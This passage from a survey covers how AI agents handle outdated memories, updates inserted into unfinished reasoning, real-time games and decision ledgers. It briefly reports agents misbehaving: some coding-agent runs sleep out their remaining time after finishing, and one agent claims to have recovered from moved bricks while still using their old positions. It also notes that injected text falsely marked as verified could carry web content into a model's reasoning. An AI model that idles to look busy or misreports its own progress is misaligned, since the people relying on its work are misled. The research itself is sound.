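The broken leg will heal, which raises a different problem. To keep the answer key correct, Chao and colleagues had a model estimate the latest date on which the new remark would still apply, and set the questions no later than that date. If a user has six more weeks in a cast, the question comes before the six weeks are over. An assistant that never suggested cycling again would therefore lose no points on this test. CUPMEM keeps the old note in its archive, but Chao and colleagues describe no step for restoring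 it once the leg heals. A better note would be "not cycling because of a broken leg; ask again in mid-May", which treats the injury like any other fact that needs a later check.

Another weakness of STALE is that every scenario contains a conflict, so the test can't measure how often CUPMEM discards notes that are still true. Under a literal reading of the grading rules, an assistant could pass every direct question and every question that assumes the old state by replying that the user's situation may have changed. Even if it failed every open request, it would score 67% overall, one point below CUPMEM. This doesn't mean that CUPMEM works that way. The belief-revision test by Wilie and colleagues included cases where the right response was to change nothing, and STALE needs them too.

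The travel assistant can check the bicycle note by asking Ines, "There is a faster train, but it doesn't carry bicycles. Will you have yours with you?" If she kept a second bike, she can say so, and the assistant can store her answer with the date.

### Checking the draft before sending it

Another approach leaves the notes alone and checks the answer. Sun and He used a program called StateAuditor to review each answer Claude Sonnet 5 drafted and rewrite any that relied on an outdated belief.

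Comparing each claim in a draft with the user's history works poorly for open requests, because the draft often relies on an outdated belief without stating it. A list of weekend ideas may consist entirely of places in Seattle without saying that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 listed the assumptions behind drafts, it found the outdated belief for 88% of direct questions and for every question that assumed the old state, but for only 38% of open requests. Asking it to reason step by step, or giving it examples, lowered the figure for open requests to 13%.

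StateAuditor therefore also works in the other direction, first listing what has changed in the user's life and then checking whether the draft fits each current value. In the newer of its two versions, a model has to support each proposed change with two quotations from the history. Ordinary code checks that both quotations appear there and that the one for the new state is later, and StateAuditor then corrects the draft. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, averaged over both types of conflict.

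| Version | Direct | Assumes the old state | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from excerpts, no check | 45.3 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 39.5 |
| First version of StateAuditor | 73.5 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| With quoted changes | 71.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

Checking the draft produced most of the improvement. The quoted changes added 5 points more, mainly on open requests. To test whether extra computation explained those 5 points, Sun and He gave the first version the same evidence and number of model calls, but not the quoted changes. It scored 69.2%, so the quoted changes account for most of the 5 points.

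The checks on the quotations establish only that one remark is newer than another, not that it replaces the older one. When Sun and He gave the code 290 correctly dated pairs in which the newer remark did not replace the older, it accepted all of them. On a separate set of 120 harder scenarios, the program did not improve results.

Sun and He also tested questions for which nothing had changed, which STALE doesn't do. The full program altered 80% of the answers to these questions, mostly by adding a request for confirmation, and reviewers (also language models) judged most of those requests unnecessary. A version that made only corrections altered 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE, 1.3 points below the full program. That version seems the better choice for a travel assistant with thousands of ordinary conversations a day, because it wouldn't constantly ask users to confirm things.

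### An agent that returns to a changed project

The same problem arises when several agents share a task and one of them pauses. Suppose an agent saves an itinerary, and during its pause the others change the hotel and the railway reschedules the train. If the agent then reloads all its notes, it will act on outdated details, but if it starts without any notes, it will lose the details that are still correct.

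Xiong and colleagues built TRACE to sort an agent's saved notes when the agent returns to its work. It compares the notes saved when the agent left with a record of what has happened since. It removes notes that a later entry explicitly replaces, then uses a model to propose events that might undermine the others and to check each suspected link. From the remaining notes, it picks a short set that covers the agent's unfinished tasks. If it can't cover them, it doesn't let the agent resume with incomplete notes.

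They adapted the dependent-attribute half of STALE to this situation and tried it with three models. Reloading everything scored 6 to 8%, and starting with nothing scored 9 to 16%. TRACE scored 52% with Qwen3.5-122B, 89% with Gemini 3 Flash and 54% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 19 to 28 points higher than the best of the methods that use less compute.

CUPMEM was more accurate still, scoring 81% to TRACE's 59% on the 60 scenarios Xiong and colleagues used to compare them, but it used about 2 million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE. TRACE's score also fell with longer absences, from 73% in the group with the shortest to 43% in the group with the longest. TRACE brought no consistent benefit on a test in which later messages stated the changes openly, so a team whose shared records already mark what each entry replaces may not need it.

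A third test shows why the number of right answers can be misleading here. With Qwen, TRACE made 96% of the valid information available and rejected 99% of the outdated information. An agent that started with nothing preserved none of the valid information, yet it answered 96% of the questions correctly, compared with 94% for TRACE. The questions evidently required little from the agent's old notes. The test therefore confirms that TRACE can separate valid notes from outdated ones, but it doesn't show that doing so improves the agent's work.

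### Recognising a hole and avoiding it

In all these tests, a model that fails gives a bad answer. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) makes the consequences of failure easier to see with SpatialSTALE, a test based on a simple game. An agent crosses a grid of 64 squares, and the game ends if it steps into a hole in the ice. The agent has a note about each square, such as "safe to walk". The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, and show the agent the whole current grid as text or a picture.

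They first asked models which notes were outdated. The score, F1, combines missed notes and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correctly flagged}}{2\times\text{correctly flagged}+\text{wrongly flagged}+\text{missed}}$$

If nine notes are outdated and a model flags nine, eight of them correctly, it scores 16/18, or 0.89. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all averaged above 0.88 when they read the grids as text. When they were given as pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 dropped to 0.067, and its judgments, though still fluent, hardly depended on the picture.

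Next, the agents had to cross the ice. The table shows how often GPT-4o fell into a hole when it read the grid as text and about nine of the 64 notes were outdated. Each row covers 250 games.

| Notes given to the agent | Games that ended in a hole |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| All, including outdated ones | 74.4% |
| Those left after a model removed the ones it judged outdated | 31.6% |

With the old notes in its context, the agent walked into a hole in three out of four games, even though it could see every hole. Removing the notes that a model judged outdated prevented most of these deaths. Using perfect labels instead of the model's judgments didn't significantly improve the results further. How well a model spotted outdated notes also didn't explain the remaining differences in how well it crossed the ice. GPT-4o still died in 28% of games when it had no notes to mislead it, so its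 choice of moves caused much of the remaining danger.

The game makes discarding notes look safer than it usually is. The agent always sees the whole grid, so even a correct note adds no information. A robot in a building has to remember rooms it can't see, and if its software deletes a correct note about a blocked corridor, the robot may not detect the blockage until it gets there.

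## When the world changes while the model is still reasoning

In the ice game, the grid stayed the same while the agent worked out its next step. Most tests of language models also keep the facts of the problem fixed while the model reasons, however long that takes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, call this the frozen-world assumption.

The assumption does little harm when a model answers in two seconds. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, all based on what its context contained at the start. According to Wu and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS needs more than six minutes on average for one problem from a standard programming test. Agents often take longer. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), three leading agents worked on 222 tasks without a time limit, and the median run took between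 6 and 13 minutes, depending on the agent.

A premise can become false while the model is reasoning, just as it can between two messages. Suppose the travel assistant reads Saturday's timetable at 18:00 on Thursday and reasons for ten minutes. If the railway reschedules the 09:40 train at 18:04, the plan will be out of date before Ines sees it.

### Inserting a correction into unfinished reasoning

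A model takes in nothing new while it writes, but the software that runs it can stop it after any token, add text to the context and let it continue. If $q$ is the problem, $r_{:X}$ the reasoning up to the stopping point $X$, and $u$ the update, the model $M$ produces the rest of its reasoning $r'$ and its answer $a'$ from all three:

$$M(q,\,r_{:X},\,u)\mapsto(r'_{X:},\,a')$$

Wu and colleagues used this to test whether models revise their reasoning. They altered existing problems so that a model needed the update to reach the right answer. One original problem asks for the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length. The answer is 31. The altered version asks for the least possible perimeter when two sides are 10 units and the third has a prime length, so its answer is 22. The update restores the original conditions. GPT-5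 drafted the changes, and the researchers checked every one.

The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions, ranging from school exercises (GSM8K) to a hard competition (AIME), and from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. For each problem, the researchers measured the length of the model's full reasoning, then inserted the update at points between 10% and 90% of that length.

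Accuracy generally fell as the update came later, by up to 60% in the worst cases. Recalling published answers can't have made the drop look smaller than it was, because the models almost never gave those answers when they got the altered problems without an update.

When a late update arrives, the context already contains most of a solution to the original problem. That text repeats the old numbers many times, so the old values may compete with the new ones, as they did in the lists of Guo and colleagues. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it did identify another cause, which Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The models often generated text questioning whether the update was right, then carried on as before. In one example, the update replaces a score range of 0 to $y$ with 1 to $y$. The model's reasoning mentions the change, returns to the original statement, and then alternates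 between the two.

At the 30% point, the researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt, although self-doubt was rare in GPT-OSS. GPT-5 classified the errors and agreed with the researchers on 88% of 50 sampled cases. The system prompt had told the models to expect updates in exactly this format, so the doubt didn't come from a lack of warning.

### Telling the model that the update is genuine

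The researchers then surrounded the update with a short passage written as if the model had produced it. The passage says, in the first person, that the update comes from the user, that the model has verified this, and that the reasoning now continues from the new information. This restored accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but helped only partly on the competition problems, and Qwen3 still often failed on programming after an update. A reworded passage worked about as well.

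The software wrote the claim that the update had been verified, and the model continued from it, but nobody had verified anything. This is harmless in an experiment where every update is true. In a real product, the software should add such a passage only to messages whose sender it has checked. Otherwise, a sentence on a web page could enter the reasoning falsely marked as verified.

Every update in the test was necessary and correct, so the test didn't measure how many false or irrelevant updates the guided models would have accepted. Some of the self-doubt may be the same caution that stops a model from obeying instructions in a document.

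An operator can also discard the reasoning and start again with the corrected problem. If the update arrives after 90% of the reasoning, restarting brings the total to about 190% of the original length. GPT-OSS with the added passage never needed more than 110% on the programming problems, and its accuracy was about the same no matter when the update arrived. Continuing is clearly better for that model, but a restart may be worth the extra time for Qwen3 on programming.

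The evidence comes almost entirely from open models, because companies with closed models don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning. As a workaround, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4 Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its thoughts as part of its answer. The same failures appeared, but the model was much weaker in this mode, so the test reveals little about how it normally reasons.

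### Asking for a faster answer

If a long line of reasoning may go out of date, the software could prompt the model to finish sooner. Wu and colleagues tested this too. Telling models to hurry reduced accuracy only slightly on easy problems, but by up to 30% on hard ones. Most of that drop occurred because models stopped reasoning almost immediately, a failure the researchers call "panic".

In one case, GPT-OSS was computing the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. Before the request, it had correctly found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and was checking that figure. Only one draw wins the grand prize, so the correct answer is 1 in 115. The rushed solution used the right counts but gave 1 in 105.

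The request did the most damage when it came early in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B panicked on 30.5% of the competition problems when the request came after 30% of its reasoning, and on 4.6% when it came after 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B.

Software can also cut the reasoning short by closing that part of the output and requiring an answer. The models then often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared as comments in the code. Limiting reasoning tokens alone therefore doesn't guarantee a quick reply.

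### Games that don't wait

In those experiments, the problem changed only once, at a time set by the software. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that move on at a fixed pace whether or not the agent has decided what to do. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it collects food that soon disappears while avoiding walls and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently.

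The games measure time in tokens so that the results don't depend on the speed of the computer. At the slowest setting, the game moves one step for every 32,000 tokens the agent writes, and at the fastest, one step for every 4,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action before the next step, the game applies a default one. In Snake, for example, the snake keeps going in the same direction.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. A reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action at every step. A planning agent uses the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to write a plan for several steps while the game continues. AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 plans without interruption, and V3 reads the latest state of the game and R1's unfinished reasoning towards the end of each step, then chooses an action. V3's instructions describe R1's reasoning as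 a reference that may no longer fit the current state of the game.

The table shows scores at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, where 1 corresponds to the best result observed in a game.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

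The planning agent did best of the three agents when it had plenty of time and worst when it had little. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about the position at step 1 when the game had reached step 3, and its plan then steered the snake into a wall. The reactive agent always saw the current position, but it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. As the games went from easy to hard at 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

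AgileThinker succeeded because part of an old plan often remains useful. Two steps after R1 produces a plan, its list of moves no longer starts from the right square, but its conclusion that the nearest food leads into a trap can still be true, so V3 can use that conclusion and ignore the moves.

At 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker lost its advantage in Snake, scoring 0.42 against the reactive agent's 0.48. On the hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 and AgileThinker 0.39 at the same setting. Under enough time pressure, the planner's output may contribute too little to be worth reading.

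Wen and colleagues also ran the three agents in real time, and AgileThinker again scored highest in every game. But DeepSeek's service took about 0.05 seconds per token, so each step lasted six minutes, which would suit planning a timetable better than responding to traffic.

### Training a model while the clock runs

AgileThinker divides the work between two models according to a fixed scheme. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to think and when to act. They describe the problem as follows. The world is in state $s_t$ and moves on after every $\Delta$ tokens. If the model has chosen an action $\hat a_t$ by then, the world applies it, and otherwise the world changes without one:

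$$s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t),\qquad a_t=\begin{cases}\hat a_t & \text{if the action is ready within }\Delta\text{ tokens}\\ \text{no action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function $\mathcal{T}$ defines how the world changes. If $\Delta$ is larger than the model ever needs, the action is always ready in time, so the frozen world is a special case.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training makes the more successful attempts more likely. They added three things. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned. The software inserted each new game state into the reasoning as soon as it occurred, rather than after the model's next action. The software also gradually shortened each game step from 1,600 tokens to the target length. To reach 50 tokens, it shortened the step by about a fifth after every 40 rounds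 of training.

They tested the method on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. In each game, they trained the model on three tasks and also tested it on a fourth. The table shows results for the fourth Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and return. A loss by waiting means a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning.

| Training | Tokens per game step | Won | Lost by waiting | Lost by a bad move |
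|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a frozen world | 400 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| In a frozen world | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on thinking | 400 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| With a fixed limit on thinking | 50 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| With all three additions | 400 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| With all three additions | 50 | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The model from the frozen world never made a bad move, but it often took too long to move at all. With a fixed limit, it stopped running late but started making bad moves. At 200 tokens per step, the fixed-limit model already won only 28% of its games, compared with 92% for the model with all three additions.

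An experiment with Snake shows what each addition contributed. On practised tasks at 200 tokens per step, practice in a moving game raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56, and inserting new states into the reasoning raised it to 0.94. At 50 tokens, the inserted states added only 5 points, but gradually increasing the pace then raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85. Wu and colleagues used similar updates, but their model had not practised with them. This suggests that training could reduce self-doubt more reliably than a reassuring passage, though nobody has compared the two on the same problems.

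Schneider and colleagues report average gains in reward of 33% on practised tasks and 55% on unpractised ones. These gains are measured against the best alternative that hadn't practised under time pressure, which excludes the fixed-limit model. That model was the closest competitor, and the advantage over it is smaller: on unpractised tasks, their method earned 83% of the possible reward on average and the fixed-limit model earned 61%. The study covers only one small model and two simple games. The method also requires trainers to control the pace of the world, which they can do in a simulation but not on a real railway.

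### How long to think

The two kinds of loss in Frogger pull in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how to balance them. Suppose Ines wants a cheap combination of trains. The assistant reads the list of seats once and then reasons for $t$ minutes. The chance that it has found a good plan by then is $1-e^{-kt}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Other customers buy seats too, and the chance that the ones in the plan are still free is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The plan works only if it is good and the seats are free:

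$$P(t)=\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)e^{-\lambda t}$$

The table uses $k=0.5$ per minute and assumes that the seats in a plan last ten minutes on average, so $\lambda=0.1$.

| Minutes of reasoning | Good plan found | Seats still free | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 36% |
| 2 | 63% | 82% | 52% |
| 3.6 | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| 10 | 99% | 37% | 37% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 14% | 14% |

Ten minutes of reasoning gives a nearly perfect plan that works about as often as one made in a minute. The best time is where the slope of $P$ is zero:

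$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{k}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here the assistant should reason for 3.6 minutes. If the seats lasted 100 minutes on average, it should reason for 7.9 minutes, and the plan would work 91% of the time. If they lasted one minute on average, it should stop after 49 seconds, and the plan would work only 15% of the time.

Checking the seats again before booking would prevent a failed purchase, but the time spent reasoning would still be lost. With ten minutes of reasoning per attempt, the seats would still be free in 37% of attempts, so the assistant would need 2.7 attempts on average, or 27 minutes. The assistant would do better if the software inserted each sale into the reasoning as it happened, provided that the model treated the update as correct and kept the parts of the plan that the sale didn't affect.

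The numbers are invented, and real plans rarely fail so completely, since there may be a decent alternative to a sold-out train. The formula also assumes that more reasoning always improves the plan, which was often not the case in AgentTime. The longest time the researchers requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for 62 to 64% of tasks and higher at the longest for only 23 to 25%. On tasks where the score stays the same, further reasoning only gives the premises more time to become false.

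### Whether agents know how long they take

To choose its own thinking time, an agent would have to know roughly how long it needs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. They first asked each agent for a forecast, then timed a separate run. The size of an error is the factor by which the forecast misses:

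$$\text{deviation}=\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{runtime}},\ \frac{\text{runtime}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 minutes for a 5-minute run therefore has a deviation of 2, and so does a forecast of 5 minutes for a 10-minute run. The table shows typical values over the 222 tasks. For the last two columns, the researchers asked each agent to work for a given time. A run was on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

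| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Deviation of forecast | Requested runs on time | Deviation from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 63% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | 39% | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 4% | 2.9 |

Most forecasts were too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because an agent that expects to take longer will check its premises too often rather than too rarely. But it may give up on a useful plan that seems too slow.

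Astra was far better at working for a requested time than at forecasting how long it would take. It could check a clock while working and stop when the time was up, but it had to make forecasts from the task description. Fable mostly took as long as the task required. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. Running each model in the other's software changed little, so most of the difference comes from the models.

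An agent can run for its full allotted time without working for all of it. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to sleep until the time was up. This would be a poor use of the time for an assistant with a timetable in its context, because the facts would get older without the plan improving.

The agents could estimate the length of a finished run well, but only from timestamps and other signs of time in the text. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed these signs from the record, the factor rose to 5.4. For Astra and Fable it rose to about 2.6. The software should therefore insert the elapsed time into the text during long reasoning. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, with one wording of the request, so small differences between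 the agents mean little.

### Devices that need time to act

An agent that controls equipment also has to allow for the time its actions take. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 11 kinds of task with cameras, robot arms, laboratory instruments and household devices, many of them simulated. In the household tasks, conditions such as temperature keep changing while the agent observes and reasons. Fifteen of these tasks had time requirements, such as running a device for a set period or getting a room to its target by a deadline.

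Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the time requirements on 10 of the 15 tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each did so on 8. With so few tasks, a difference of two could be due to chance. But all three averaged between 92 and 95% on the household tasks overall, so an average score can hide frequent timing failures.

In many failed runs, the agents had scheduled an action, but the device wasn't in the required state when the test checked it later, or the room missed its target. Suppose a bedroom has to be warm by ten o'clock. If an agent schedules the heating to start at ten, the bedroom will still be cold then. The agent has to estimate how long the room takes to warm up, start the heating early enough, and check the temperature before the deadline. The surrounding software also made a difference. When Opus 5 ran in another program, Hermes, it sometimes never set up the later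 actions.

Old position estimates also caused errors in a simulated test in which robot arms built Lego structures. In one case, two connected bricks drifted about 21 millimetres. Astra treated this as minor settling and reused the earlier coordinates. In another, supporting bricks had moved by 66 to 73 millimetres. Opus 5 reported that it had recovered from the problem, but then planned to place the next brick where the support used to be.

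## When the world changes between a decision and its execution

An assistant can account for every change while it reasons and still fail, because the world may change again in the hours before the user acts on its decision. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) begins with an invented case. At 13:05, a user asks for a restaurant where they can have dinner at 20:30 without a booking. The assistant picks Lovage Corner, the best-rated one within walking distance. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that, starting at 19:50, urgent repairs at the Gorran substation will cut power to every area it supplies. The substation supplies the restaurant's district.

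The choice was right at 13:05 but will be wrong at 20:30. The notice mentions neither the restaurant nor the district, so a search for either name won't find it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a "time of check to time of use" gap, in which an agent reads the state of something in one step and acts in a later step as if nothing had changed.

### Six times in the life of a decision

Merimi and colleagues describe a decision by six times. The table applies them to Ines's journey, with invented clock times.

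| Time | What happens | Ines's journey |
|---|---|---|
| $t_w$ | Somebody writes the evidence | 1 September: the ferry company publishes its timetable |
| $t_v$ | The software last verifies it | Friday 17:00 |
| $t_d$ | The model decides | Friday 18:00 |
| $t_r$ | The last chance to revise the decision passes | Saturday 08:45, when Ines leaves for the station |
| $t_a$ | The user acts | Saturday 09:25, when the train departs |
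| $t_e$ | The outcome becomes known | Saturday 12:15, when the ferry leaves or doesn't |

The age of the evidence when the user acts has two parts:

$$t_a-t_v=(t_d-t_v)+(t_a-t_d)$$

A fresh lookup can reduce the time between verification and decision to almost nothing, but it can't shorten the time between decision and action, which depends on the task. If news appears during that time, the decision can still be changed as long as the assistant gets the news before the revision deadline. The grid operator's notice came at 18:40, and the diner could change restaurants until 19:00. If the ferry company reports the storm at three in the morning, the assistant has almost six hours to warn Ines.

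### The freshness ceiling

Suppose a fact changes every ten days on average, and three days pass between the decision and the action. By the survival formula used earlier for rechecking, the probability that the fact still holds at the time of action is:

$$P=e^{-\lambda(t_d-t_v)}\,e^{-\lambda(t_a-t_d)}\le e^{-\lambda(t_a-t_d)}=e^{-3/10}=74\%$$

Merimi and colleagues call this upper limit the freshness ceiling. If the software last checked the fact a day before the decision, the probability is 67%. Checking at the moment of the decision would raise it to 74%, but no check at that time or earlier can remove the remaining 26% risk.

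The ceiling is lower for a decision that depends on several facts, because the rates of independent facts add up, as they did for rechecking:

$$P(\text{all still true})\le e^{-(t_a-t_d)(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n)}$$

With three facts that each change every ten days, the ceiling drops to 41%. Facts the assistant never wrote down also count, such as which substation supplies the district. The chance that all the facts hold is higher if they tend to change together. For example, one power cut may both close the restaurant and stop the trams.

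The formula also assumes that nothing known on the day of the decision reveals the coming change. If the ferry company announces on Monday that it won't sail on Saturday, a check on Friday will find the announcement. A fact that can become true again, as when the ferry resumes after a day, may also be more likely to be true than the ceiling allows.

A changed fact does no harm if somebody revises the decision in time. Suppose the user in the three-day example can change the plan until two hours before acting. If the assistant learned of every change immediately and always responded correctly, only a change in those last two hours could spoil the plan. The chance of such a change is about 0.8%.

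### Counting the decisions that end up right

Real assistants miss some news and misread some of what they receive. Merimi and colleagues use the following formula for $A$, the share of decisions that are right in the end:

$$A=(1-\pi)K+\pi\left[\rho S+(1-\rho)L\right]$$

The table defines the other terms and gives invented values for an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | Share of all decisions that should change | 40% |
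| $K$ | Share of sound decisions that the model keeps | 90% |
| $\rho$ | Share of the decisions needing change that receive the decisive news | 75% |
| $S$ | Share that the model changes when the decisive news arrives | 95% |
| $L$ | Share that the model changes when it should, although the decisive news never arrived | 10% |

In an example with 1,000 decisions, 600 should stand, and the model keeps 540 of them. The other 400 should change. The decisive news reaches the model in 300 of those cases, and it changes 285 of them. It also changes 10 of the 100 that the news didn't reach, which is the right result for the wrong reason. That makes 835 decisions right, or 83.5%. The formula only counts cases, so it holds for any system and no experiment can refute it, though experiments can measure its terms.

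Sending the model more news may not improve its accuracy. Suppose the software delivers all the decisive news, but with so much irrelevant news that the model keeps only 75% of its sound decisions. Accuracy is then $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.95$, or 83%, slightly worse than before. If the model still kept 88% of them, accuracy would be 90.8%.

### A ledger with conditions to watch for

To deliver the grid operator's notice, the software has to recognize that the substation is relevant to the dinner. Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger, a stored list of decisions that the user hasn't acted on yet. Each entry contains the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the time of action, the revision deadline, and a dossier of background facts that the assistant found while deciding.

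The dossier for Lovage Corner has 12 facts, but only two matter to someone walking to dinner. Locals call its district Chime Green, and the Gorran substation supplies its power. The other facts include that a tram line stops in the district and that a different substation powers the floodlights at the football ground.

When a news item appears, a program called a router compares it with all open decisions and sends it to the three that match best. At the revision deadline, the model reads the decision's entry and the news sent to it, then keeps or changes its choice. If a decision has received no news, the software keeps it without calling the model.

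The router's results depend on which text it searches. The request and the evidence name the restaurant and the district but not the substation. Searching the whole dossier would catch the substation, but it would also bring in news about the tram line and the floodlights.

The ledger therefore adds watch conditions. When the model makes the decision, it also writes three to eight descriptions of events that would stop the user's plan. It is instructed to name everything the plan depends on, any other names for those things, and whatever those things depend on in turn, and to leave out anything the user doesn't need. A suitable condition here would be "power cut in the Bellhaven district (Chime Green) or a fault at the Gorran substation".

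### Whether the news reached the right decision

The main test of watch conditions used 128 fictional decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups. Half of the decisions should change. A quarter of the decisive notices named the chosen option, a quarter named something the option depended on according to the evidence, a quarter used another name for that thing, and a quarter named something further up the chain of dependencies, such as a substation. The test also included 96 traps, which were notices about things a dossier mentions only in passing.

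The table shows how much news each method delivered and what share of decisions ended up right. The methods in rows two to five match words, and the "related news" row uses the researchers' own labels.

| News sent to the model | Decisive notices delivered | Traps delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Names the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
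| Matches the decision text | 62.5% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Matches the text or dossier | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Matches the text or watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| All related news, nothing else | 100% | 0 | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |
| Everything published | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The software keeps every decision that receives no news, so the score in the top row can only equal the share of decisions that Merimi and colleagues designed to stand. They present this row as confirmation of the freshness ceiling, but no model took part in it, and it doesn't test whether real facts change at a constant rate.

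The gain from watch conditions is probably not due to chance. Claude was right only with watch conditions on 21 decisions and right only with plain text matching on 5. Plain matching delivered only 6 of the 16 notices that used another name and 2 of the 16 that named something further up the chain.

For Claude, searching the whole dossier worked about as well as watch conditions. The conditions helped Ministral more because they let through far fewer traps. But Claude wrote the conditions for all three models, so a company that uses only a small model may not get the same benefit. In an easier test, where the news named the option or its stated dependency, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own conditions. It scored 62.7% with them and 71.8% when the router compared the news with the decision text, though that difference could be due to chance. Watch conditions also did no better than this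 comparison in a second test with direct references and more misleading notices.

Once a decisive notice arrived, the three models in the table changed their decision in 91 to 100% of cases. Merimi and colleagues conclude that delivering the notice is enough to produce a needed change. This is convincing for Claude, but Ministral also changed 81% of the decisions that should have stood when the news was related but not decisive, and a model that changes its decisions after almost any news will also change them after decisive news.

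Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B were exceptions. When Qwen3-8B received every published notice, more than 100 per decision, it made only 60% of the needed changes where the decisive notice named the option, and 33% where the notice named a dependency. Mistral 7B, an older model, made 49% of the needed changes, counting only its valid answers, even when it received only the decisive notice.

### Abandoning sound decisions

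The weaker models often reacted to the announcement of a change without working out whether it would affect the user. The next table shows the share of sound decisions that each model kept after receiving only related news. Each row covers 16 decisions per model.

| Related news | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 100% | 31% | 0% |
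| A disruption that ends before the activity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless news | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| A disruption to something the user doesn't need | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |

If the power had gone off at noon and come back at six, Qwen3-235B and Ministral would probably still have sent the diner elsewhere. Both models made this mistake in every such case, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore changes that weren't in effect during the activity.

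Ordinary code can do this comparison. A disruption from $b$ to $e$ affects an activity that starts at $t_a$ and lasts $h$ hours only if:

$$b<t_a+h\quad\text{and}\quad e>t_a$$

The substation works run from 19:50 to 00:15 and the dinner from 20:30 to 22:30, so both conditions hold. In the test with more misleading notices, Merimi and colleagues tried a filter that checks only the first condition, and it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. With 75 decisions, that gain could be due to chance, but a filter that also checked the end time would remove the cases that the model got wrong most consistently.

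The notices in these tests are all true and clearly state their start and end times. On the open internet, a false report would easily mislead a model that abandons a booking whenever it reads about a closure. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking the user to confirm important changes.

Switching is also safer in the tests than it usually is, because the researchers ensured that no notice ever affected the alternative option. In a real power cut, the second restaurant might have lost power too, or be full of people who had planned to eat at the first, so the assistant would have to check the alternative before recommending it.

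### Values that change before an agent submits them

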